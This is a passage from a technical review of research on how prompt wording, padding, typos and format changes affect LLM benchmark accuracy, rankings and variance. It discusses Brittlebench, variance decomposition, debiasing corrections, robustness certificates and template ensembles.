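The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers tested two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They also tested six open models, three each from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama families.

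With one run per condition, Romanou and colleagues could estimate only two parts, the variance between items and the variance within them. Their brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. For one model, with $W_b$ as the within-item variance on benchmark $b$ and $V_b$ as the total variance, it is

$$\Pi=\frac{\sum_b W_b}{\sum_b V_b}.$$

The estimated share of score variation due to wording was about one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These estimates are upper bounds, and the data don't show how far below them the true shares lie. The worked example shows that the gap between the bound and the true share can be large when decoding is random, but it should be smaller for a model that gives nearly the same output each time it runs on the same prompt.

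The share also depends on which perturbations a study includes, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. A harsher set would raise it for every model.

A model can have a high score even if its answers rarely change. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of error on every question each time the wording changes. All of its variance lies within items, so its score is 100%. Model B always gets 40% of the questions right, always gets another 40% wrong, and is right half the time on the rest, so its score is 20%. But model B's results differ between two wordings of the same question 10% of the time, compared with 4% for model A.

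Romanou and colleagues also calculate the score for each benchmark by summing over models. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA lies within items, while differences between items account for most of it on the other four benchmarks. They suggest that many models are now similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA and differ mainly in robustness. The calculation can't show this, because it adds up each model's own variance without comparing models. Guessing could also produce a high score on a hard test like GPQA, since a model that picks a letter at random for each wording would score 100% on this measure.

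### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples. Negative values are gains. Romanou and colleagues report the most damaging perturbation in each group. The word-level averages are calculated from their results for the six individual perturbations.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level, worst | Word-level, average | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrasing, worst |
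|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 14.8 | −1.8 |

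Reporting only the worst perturbation makes the typical effect look larger than it is. Typos and deleted stop words lowered every model's score by at least 4 points, but spaces around punctuation had almost no effect on most models. The choice also affects how models compare, since Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest word-level drop when only the worst perturbation is counted, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have smaller drops on average. The differences between models are also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

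The headline figure, an average loss of up to about 21%, is the padding result for Llama-3.1-8B. The first version of the paper put the maximum at about 12%. Adding quotation marks around the prompt lowered this model's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, a relative loss of about half. This is an extreme case, since the same padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Some of this loss probably comes from answers that the scoring software couldn't find, because it counts only a letter inside a marked field. Random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% with quotation marks as padding when the prompt included worked examples. A model that gave a letter every time would be unlikely to score that low. The padding may have made the model stop using the required format. That is a failure for anyone who relies on the format, but it doesn't show that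 the model could no longer follow the question.

GPT-5's accuracy fell, oddly, into two separate ranges. It was between 73.2% and 74.8% on clean prompts and under all three kinds of padding, but between 68.3% and 70.4% under ten other perturbations. One of the ten was adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's accuracy by more than 1.1 points. The ten perturbations may happen to lower accuracy by similar amounts, or something besides the wording, such as a setting, may have differed between the two sets of runs. Repeating the clean prompts alongside each perturbation would have provided the baseline needed to tell which.

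Romanou and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Gemma 3-4B, Mistral-8B and Phi-4-mini, with 12 perturbations and three benchmarks. Padding again caused the largest drops, from 8 to 18 points. Accuracy fell steadily as they added more typos to prompts for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, while extra spaces and line breaks had irregular and mostly mild effects.

On open-ended tasks, some scores fell sharply. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the errors into their code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run. HumanEval prompts contain the beginning of a program, and a space inside a variable name breaks it, so these changes arguably don't preserve the code's meaning.

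In Brittlebench, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 65.1% to 20.5%. Zhuo and colleagues measured 95.6% for the same model on clean GSM8K. Brittlebench's lower starting score suggests that the prompt template or answer extraction was already lowering the score, and padding may have made that problem worse. Llama-3.3-70B, which started at 53.8%, gained 11.8 points from augmentation.

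### Rankings, combined changes and reasoning

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so the milder perturbations mostly caused small changes in the ranking.

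Some changes in ranking are clearly real. Qwen3-8B averages 2.8 points more than Qwen3-4B on clean prompts, but 6.5 points less with quotation marks. Other changes may involve models that were almost tied. Resubmitting the clean prompts could also have changed some rankings, and without that comparison it's not possible to tell from the 63% figure how many changes the wording caused.

Combining two perturbations usually did more harm than either alone, and the second rarely offset the first. In a case study of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the order of the perturbations mattered. However, Qwen3-8B is unusually sensitive to padding. The check on whether edits preserve meaning also covered only single perturbations, and two edits are more likely than one to remove something the answer depends on.

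Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust. Romanou and colleagues compared it with direct answers under typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Across 83,870 questions, the model was right only with reasoning in 3,413 cases and only without it in 1,454. The perturbations lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with direct answers (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with reasoning (from 93.0% to 90.6%).

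This analysis left out every question for which the software couldn't extract an answer. In the main results, the same three kinds of perturbation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 5 points on average. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so missing answers may explain only part of the difference between the two results.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the perturbation leaves the reasoning intact. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the reasoning on altered prompts about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale, and it gave higher ratings to reasoning that led to correct answers. But the judge's instructions included the correct answer, so its ratings could have reflected whether the reasoning was heading there, even though it was instructed to ignore this. This weakens the evidence that better reasoning caused the better results.

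### Which errors shrink with more items, wordings or runs

The wording part has two components, a shift shared by all items and effects that differ between items. A benchmark score averages over items, which reduces the second component more than the first. In the worked example, average accuracy is 0.8 with wording 1 and 0.5 with wording 2, each 0.15 from the overall average. The shared shift therefore accounts for $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ of the wording part, and the effects that differ between items account for the remaining 0.0025.

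Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of error. For one model at one temperature, the variance of the average score over $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs is essentially

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

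More items reduce every term except the shared effect of wording. More wordings reduce every term except the one for items, and more runs reduce only the last term. With the variances from the worked example, the standard errors are:

| Design | Model calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one wording for all, one run | 100 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 items, one wording for all, one run | 1,000 | 15.1 |
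| 100 items, one wording for all, ten runs | 1,000 | 15.3 |
| 100 items, ten wordings for all, one run | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 100 items, each with its own random wording, one run | 100 | 4.8 |

The shared effect in this example is unusually large, but it shows why using ten times as many items or runs can be almost useless. Giving each item its own random wording works better, as it does with typos, and needs no extra calls. But a company that will only ever use one prompt template doesn't need to average over others, because the shared effect is part of the score it wants to know.

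Messing demonstrates the problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. He had three LLM judges, each with five prompt variants, score 4,676 of these matches. He calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over all judges and prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result of one judge-prompt combination.

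The choice of judge can affect scores more than the wording does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when one judge scores each answer separately, adding more items cannot remove the error caused by its bias toward particular models. In results from a panel of six current judges, a single judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of questions from the MT-Bench chatbot benchmark.

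### When repeated runs help

Wang divides the variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from everything that can change the answer to a given question. Prompt formatting is a source of prediction noise, but it is measured only if the evaluator varies it. In the worked example, a test that uses only wording 1 would give a data variance of 0.04 and a prediction variance of 0.12. Neither figure would reflect the 30-point drop in score under wording 2.

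Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise, and two measurements of how much this helps seem to conflict. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. About 80% of the problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs, so further runs had little noise to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

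Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging over predictions can make a test far more sensitive. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

The two results are compatible because they describe different quantities. The 14% applies to one model's score, whose error includes the large differences in difficulty between problems. Wang compares two models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the effect of difficulty. Temperature also matters. The programming study used 0.3, while Wang's finding holds mainly at 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger than prediction noise at 0.2 but smaller at 0.8.

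Adding new items is therefore usually better than repeating runs for estimating a single model's score. In the programming study, repetition becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 model calls. Two or three runs are still useful for measuring how much scores vary between runs. The same study found that 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on its leaderboard were too close to separate statistically. Changes of order between such close neighbours are weak evidence about robustness to wording.

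Repeated calls also have to produce new outputs. Anand found that a gateway between his software and the models had returned a stored copy of the first response for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the variation between runs look like zero.

### Prompts that differ in more than surface form

Messing estimated that all the terms involving the prompt together made up only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, far below the half reported for Brittlebench's open models. He used 200 questions, four prompt variants, three models, three temperatures and eight runs per combination. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four variants.

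Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance in the average score, while Brittlebench's figure of one half is a share of the variance in single answers. Item-specific effects and run-to-run noise fully affect a single answer but mostly average out in a score. Messing's figure is also smaller because it averages over four prompts, and with only one it would be about 10%. His variants also changed the prompts less, since they all kept the task, the question and the answer format the same.

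A fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, shows how much this last condition matters. Many responses ran past the length limit before reaching an answer. Messing excluded the variant because it didn't ask for the same kind of output. If he had counted the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt terms' share of the variation would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. A single prompt that breaks the answer format can outweigh every other source of variation, so it helps to know how many of a study's errors are missing answers.

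Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. He treated the harness, the software that runs the model, as a prompt variant. The published intervals separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models, and his wider intervals separated none. But a harness also determines which tools the model can use and how it works through a task, so wording alone does not explain the extra variance.

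In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions about values, taken from an international survey. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model in Brittlebench. They measured run-to-run variation by running one prompt with ten random seeds. They measured the effect of the prompt by using 30 versions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. The sum of the two standard deviations was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question.

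These prompts changed more than wording. A combative tone may lead to a blunter answer, and a "world citizen" may hold different values from an "average" person. The researchers also measured run-to-run variation incompletely. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with fully deterministic settings, so it showed none, and they describe its noise figures as lower bounds. Its answers did vary with the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable.

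The difference between rewording a request and changing it is clearest in a creative task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model, enough to separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run variation. An automatic scorer rated the ideas' originality, and the researchers counted the ideas to measure fluency.

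| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36% must come mainly from prompts that asked for something different rather than from harmless rewording. Of the ten prompts, one was the baseline and five used a different strategy, such as an example, a warning against generic ideas, or the statement "You are the most creative person on the planet." The other four made smaller changes: a paraphrase, a formatting rule, a new order of information, and spelling errors. Haase and colleagues found that these four scored about the same as the baseline on originality.

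One of the four minor changes, a formatting rule that banned titles and colons, led the models to produce fewer ideas and repeat the same ones more often. Overall, the prompt had little influence on fluency, perhaps because none of the ten prompts asked for as many ideas as possible. The fluency of a single response reflects the model and random variation between runs more than the prompt.

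## Systematic shift and spread under random changes

Random perturbations can spread a model's results around their average and can also shift the average itself. Sampling more perturbations gives a more precise estimate of that shift but doesn't reduce it.

### Why random changes need not cancel

A random typo can raise a logit on one draw and lower it on the next. These effects would cancel on average if typos pushed the model's internal vectors equally in opposite directions and the model were linear, because a linear function's average output is its output at the average input.

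Language models are not linear. For example, a simplified neuron might pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. On the clean prompt, its input and output are both 1. If half of all typos add 3 to the input and the other half subtract 3, the outputs are 4 and 0. The average input is still 1, but the average output rises to 2.

The effects of typos may also fail to cancel in the input, before they reach any neuron. A typo usually replaces a common token with less common pieces, and no opposite typo makes the word more familiar.

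Zhou and colleagues call such a change in the average "perturbation-induced bias" and looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B. The model computes its logits from 4,096 internal features. For many of them, the average over altered prompt formats differed from the value on the clean prompt.

A correct answer's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. The answer flips when the margin falls below 0. Suppose the margin is 1 on the original input and input changes shift it by normally distributed amounts.

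| Effect of the typos | Mean change in margin | Standard deviation | Draws that flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, little spread | −1.5 | 0.2 | 99.4% |
| No shift, large spread | 0 | 1 | 15.9% |

With the large shift, adding 1.5 to the correct answer's logit restores the average margin to 1, five standard deviations above 0, and almost eliminates flips. With pure spread, there is no shift to undo. Raising the correct answer's logit would still prevent some flips, but a developer doesn't know in advance which answer is correct. Raising the logit of "yes" makes flips less likely when the correct answer is yes and more likely otherwise.

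### Two bounds on the change in output

Zhou and colleagues describe a perturbation as a random vector $\delta$ added to the input vector $x$ of some part of the model. If $M$ is one output of that part, such as a logit, a single draw of $\delta$ changes $M$ by $f(x,\delta)=M(x+\delta)-M(x)$. The perturbation-induced bias is the average change, $b(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta[f(x,\delta)]$. For a set of $N$ inputs, let $C$ be the largest absolute value of $b(x)$. Both bounds give a tolerance $\varepsilon$ such that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the output changes by no more than $\varepsilon$ for any input in the set.

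One of the bounds limits the spread through the model's sensitivity:

$$\varepsilon = C + c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2N}{\phi}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of coordinates in $x$, and $c$ is the largest change the perturbation can make to any one of them. The Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can magnify a change in its input. The bound requires the coordinates of $\delta$ to vary independently, which is unrealistic for text because a single typo changes many of them together.

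A Lipschitz constant is also hard to define for text itself. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) describes fundamental obstacles to using the idea in discrete domains such as language. Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these obstacles by working with vectors inside the model, but they note that parts of a language model may have no finite $\gamma$.

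Their other bound needs neither $\gamma$ nor independence. It uses $V$, the largest variance of $f$ over the inputs:

$$\varepsilon = C + \sqrt{\frac{VN}{\phi}}.$$

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with variance $V$ lies at least $t$ from its mean with probability at most $V/t^2$. For $N$ inputs, the probability that this happens for at least one is at most $NV/t^2$. Setting this bound equal to $\phi$ gives $t=\sqrt{VN/\phi}$, and adding $C$ accounts for the shift.

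Zhou and colleagues emphasize that $\varepsilon$ can't fall below $C$, however small the sensitivity or variance becomes. But it also can't fall below the spread term, however small $C$ becomes. With the values in their experiments, $N=70$ and $\phi=0.05$, that term equals 37 standard deviations. For a shift of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the tolerance is 9.0, and removing the whole shift lowers it only to 7.5, whereas the same correction eliminates nearly all flips in the example above. The bounds hold for any distribution with the stated properties, so they are far too loose to predict how often answers change.

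### When a correction helps

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from an output. Whether it works depends on which way the outputs for different questions move. In the table, a positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The correct answer is "no" for one question, which has a clean output of −1, and "yes" for the other, which has a clean output of +1. The numbers are invented, but the four cases are those that Zhou and colleagues distinguish.

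| Average shift of the "no" and "yes" questions | Outputs after the shift | Answers | Useful constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 and −1.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | Both wrong | None |
| −1.5 and −1.5 | −2.5 and −0.5 | "Yes" question wrong | Add 1.5 |
| +1.5 and +1.5 | +0.5 and +2.5 | "No" question wrong | Subtract 1.5 |
| −1.5 and +1.5 | −2.5 and +2.5 | Both right, with larger margins | None needed |

A single constant therefore cannot always correct a systematic shift. When the two questions move toward each other, each shift is perfectly predictable, but any constant that corrects one question leaves the other wrong.

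The table also shows why a correction can worsen outputs on clean prompts. The model can't distinguish perturbed prompts from clean ones, so it applies the correction to all of them. Adding 1.5 repairs the second case, but it also moves the clean "no" question from −1 to +0.5, making the answer wrong. The theorem about corrected models doesn't rule out this error, because it compares the corrected output on a perturbed prompt with the uncorrected output on the clean prompt and doesn't cover the corrected output on the clean prompt.

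### What correction recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested the base versions of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks. In one task, the model chooses the option that keeps a short story consistent. For each task and type of change, the researchers took 200 examples and made 200 altered versions of each. Format changes altered labels, for example from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". Text changes added invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos. The researchers fitted the corrections on half of the examples and tested them on another 35%, with formats they had not used for fitting.

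They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class doesn't dominate. They tried the constant correction on 23 combinations of model, two-way task and type of change, and found a suitable constant for only seven, six of which gained accuracy on perturbed prompts. On the story task, format changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 20.9 points. The constant restored 11.1 of these but lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 10.1. Text changes lowered Olmo's accuracy on the same task by 21.8 points. The constant restored 7.8 of these and raised accuracy on clean prompts by 2.7.

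The search accepted a constant only if it was among the best for accuracy and for both bounds, so some constant might still have raised accuracy in the other 16 combinations. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that the damage is usually one shift shared by all questions.

The input-dependent correction worked better. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the change in each logit from the internal features of the perturbed prompt. Fitting it requires pairs of clean and perturbed prompts, but not the correct answers. The correction is linear, so a developer can merge it into the model's last layer without adding computation when the model runs.

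The table shows the average loss of balanced accuracy relative to the clean score, and the share of that loss that the correction recovered. Zhou and colleagues average this share over tasks. The pooled share, calculated from their results for individual tasks, is the total points regained divided by the total points lost.

| Model and type of change | Loss | Recovered, task average | Recovered, pooled | Change on clean prompts |
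|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | 61% | −4.9% |
| Olmo, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | 69% | −3.7% |
| Qwen, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | 94% | −2.9% |
| Llama, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | 63% | −16.4% |
| Olmo, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | 49% | −12.8% |
| Qwen, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | 93% | −1.1% |

Llama's low task average under format changes comes mostly from one task with a loss of only 3.2%. The correction made that loss worse, for a recovery of −170%. The pooled figures, which give small losses less weight, show that the correction recovered about half or more of the damage in every row. The correction also reduced accuracy on clean prompts, by a small amount for format changes but a large amount for text changes in Llama and Olmo. Using it could therefore lower overall accuracy for a user whose prompts rarely contain such changes.

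Zhou and colleagues can adjust this trade-off with a penalty that controls how much the correction acts on clean features. On the story task, one setting removed Qwen's 2.8-point loss on clean prompts but reduced its gain on perturbed ones from 5.8 to 4.5 points. The clean results are too noisy to tune the penalty precisely. On another task, three neighbouring settings changed clean accuracy by −33.3, −10.0 and +3.3 points, while the gain on perturbed prompts hardly changed. These tests used the held-out 15% of examples, about 30 per task, so a few examples can account for large differences.

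Debiasing can remove part of the spread as well as the average shift, because its regression learns to predict the change on each individual draw. The variance-based tolerance suggests that it did, falling by 46% to 84% on average, depending on the model and type of change. Because this tolerance multiplies the spread by 37, removing the shift alone could lower it by 75% only if the shift were more than 100 standard deviations. The recovered accuracy is good evidence that much of the damage is predictable from the perturbed prompt, but it doesn't show how much was systematic shift.

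### Certificates for individual questions

A certificate here is a calculation showing that the model will answer a question correctly on at least a share $1-\phi$ of random draws. The experiments use $\phi=0.1$, so it is a form of probabilistic robustness with a tolerance of 10%. The clean margin $\rho$ has to satisfy

$$\rho > -\mu + \xi,$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in the margin and $\xi$ is an allowance for spread. With a simple Chebyshev allowance, $\xi$ is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{\phi}$, or about 3.2 standard deviations. In the earlier example with a shift of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the question would need a margin of 2.13. Without the shift it would need only 0.63, so its margin of 1 would be enough.

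Zhou and colleagues allow for perturbations whose components depend on one another by comparing the real distribution with a uniform one on a bounded region. The guarantee weakens if the real perturbations concentrate heavily in part of that region. The certificates consider only movement toward or away from a rival answer, which is a single dimension. In thousands of dimensions, such concentration could make the guarantee useless. The researchers estimated the range of this movement from half of the altered versions and checked the result on the other half. The certificate therefore depends on how well those versions represent the rest, and calculating it generally requires knowing the correct answer.

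In all six settings, correction increased the share of questions with a certificate. The last two columns give the guaranteed accuracy on perturbed versions of new questions from the same task. All figures are averages over tasks and use Chebyshev's inequality.

| Model and type of change | Certified before | Certified after | Guaranteed accuracy before | Guaranteed accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
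| Llama, format | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Olmo, format | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, format | 9.4% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama, text | 20.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Olmo, text | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen, text | 32.4% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

A more conservative calculation, based on Hoeffding's inequality, certified fewer questions. Qwen's share rose from 0% to 27.4% under format changes, while Olmo's fell from 2.7% to 1.6% under text changes.

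The tests supported the certificates. On perturbed versions of certified questions, balanced accuracy was at least 91.9% for every model and task, and usually close to 100%. But a question without a certificate can also be robust. After correction, Qwen had certificates for only 2.9% of questions in one format test, yet its accuracy on the rest was 97.8%.

The guarantee for new questions is even more cautious. If $s$ of $N$ test questions have certificates, the guaranteed accuracy is

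$$(1-\phi)\left(\frac{s}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2N}}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. The allowed probability that the test questions are misleading, $\psi$, was 0.05. With 70 questions, the square root is 0.162. On a task about choosing story titles, 94.3% of questions had a certificate after correction, which gives Qwen a guarantee of 70.2%. Its measured accuracy on perturbed held-out questions was 100%. Even if every test question had a certificate, the guarantee could not exceed 75.4%.

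### Early results on generated text

Most of these tests concern only the first token of the answer. For longer answers, Zhou and colleagues correct the model's internal vector at the last prompt token, before generation begins. They correct it only along the direction in which clean and perturbed vectors differ most consistently. They tried this on Qwen with text changes, using 275 examples per benchmark and 100 altered versions of each example.

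| Benchmark | Points lost | Recovered at layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.5 | 104.5% | 105.5% | 79.6% | −31.4% |
| GSM8K | 34.3 | 63.3% | 68.8% | 59.4% | −79.5% |
| TriviaQA | 35.9 | 87.5% | 83.4% | 58.4% | −33.7% |
| XSum | 8.9 | 123.1% | 111.8% | 56.0% | −125.9% |

The scores measure exact matches with the correct answer, except on XSum, where they measure overlap with a reference summary. Correcting an early layer recovered most of the lost score, while correcting layer 32 lowered the score further. A recovery above 100% means the corrected model scored higher on perturbed prompts than the original model did on clean ones, so the correction probably did more than undo a shift. The correction's effect on clean prompts therefore matters too, but these results cover only perturbed ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the evidence as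 preliminary.

### How far the results reach

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues kept a task for a given model only if perturbations lowered the model's accuracy by more than 1% and its balanced accuracy on clean prompts was at least 70%. This selection is reasonable for testing a repair, but it makes the typical damage and benefit look larger than they are.

Their results for Llama under format changes show how much the selection matters. They list 24 tasks, including the six selected ones.

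| Average for Llama under format changes | Six selected tasks | All 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the formats | −22.9 points | −6.4 points |
| Gain on perturbed prompts from correction | 13.9 points | 2.4 points |

Changing the format raised accuracy on eight of the 24 tasks. The correction had a median gain of only half a point over all 24 tasks and lowered accuracy on clean prompts by an average of 2.7 points. It looks useful for a task that a developer already knows is fragile, but not as a default.

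Other random changes may not shift accuracy. For example, the net effect of the added context in *Is This Your Final Answer?* centred near zero. The context may still have moved the logits, but not in a way that consistently helped or harmed the models on that benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the internal features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. They suggest that their method may work best in such cases, because the effects of many independent changes are more likely to cancel when the features vary in many directions. The correction also requires access to the model's weights, which most users of commercial models do not have.

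### Averaging over perturbed inputs

A different approach is to run the model on several perturbed versions of a prompt and combine the answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a version of this method developed for images. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) restates the guarantee. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the next $p_B$, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within the distance

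$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For probabilities of 84% and 16%, $R$ is about $\sigma$. The formula doesn't depend on whether the most common class is correct. If noise makes the classifier choose the wrong class 84% of the time, smoothing protects the wrong answer just as well.

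Averaging the margins over several draws reduces the spread but leaves the shift unchanged, as the earlier examples show. With no shift and a standard deviation of 1, a single draw gives the wrong answer 15.9% of the time. A majority vote over five draws lowers this to 3.1%, and averaging the five margins lowers it to 1.3%. With the shift of −1.5, a single draw is wrong 99.4% of the time, and combining five draws almost always gives the wrong answer.

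Ensembling is therefore a useful diagnostic test. If combining the outputs from many typo versions restores the clean answer, the errors came from spread. If the combined answer settles on the wrong option, typos have shifted the typical output. However, votes and averages can disagree when the effects are lopsided. Suppose the correct answer has a margin of 1 on the clean input, and typos lower it by 1.5 in 60% of draws and raise it by 2.25 in the rest. The average margin is still 1, but a vote over many draws would choose the wrong answer.

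*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models, so adding more noise can also reduce accuracy. For a language model, combining $K$ versions also takes $K$ times as many runs. Zhou and colleagues' input-dependent correction needs only one run per prompt, but a developer must first fit it to the task.

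### The comparison over 52 tasks

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, applied the same idea to prompt formats. Their template ensembles average the probability of each answer over five formats. Accuracy rose for every model and prediction method they tested, although smaller ensembles were sometimes unstable.

A larger comparison gave less favourable results. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested several remedies on eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and 52 tasks from Natural Instructions. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. Template ensembles reduced this gap significantly for four of the eight models, but also lowered accuracy.

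Outlying formats may explain some of the loss. With two possible answers, if four formats give the correct one a probability of 60% and a fifth gives it 5%, the average is 49% and the ensemble chooses the wrong answer. A majority vote would choose the correct answer by four to one.

Batch calibration did better, with a significant reduction for six models. It takes a batch of $B$ questions in the same format and subtracts each answer's average log-probability from its score:

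$$\text{score}(y\mid x)=\ln p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln p(y\mid x_i).$$

If a format raises the log-probability of "yes" by the same amount for every question, the average rises by that amount too, so subtracting the average removes the effect. The correction is the same for every question but is recalculated for each format, so it can remove effects that differ between formats, even if they cancel when averaged over all formats. The single constant that Zhou and colleagues fitted could not do that. The success of batch calibration suggests that much of the variation between formats comes from a preference for particular answers that is shared across many questions.

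Batch calibration assumes that the correct answers in a batch are reasonably balanced. If nearly all of them are "yes", a high average for "yes" comes from the questions, not the format, and subtracting it makes the model answer "yes" too rarely. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the method failed badly when the classes were unbalanced.

They also tried fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on examples in varied formats. This reduced the gap significantly for only one model. Adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs widened the gap and lowered accuracy compared with LoRA alone. Zhou and colleagues report more success with LoRA on Qwen, but they judged it by certificates on selected tasks, so the two results are hard to compare.

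Models were also more sensitive to format when they generated an answer greedily than when the software ranked the probabilities of the possible answers.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two larger models that are now old, on ten of the tasks. They combined the answers from different formats by majority vote because users of hosted models often can't see probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, one format | Accuracy, vote | Best-to-worst gap, one format | Gap, vote |
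|---|---|---|---|---|
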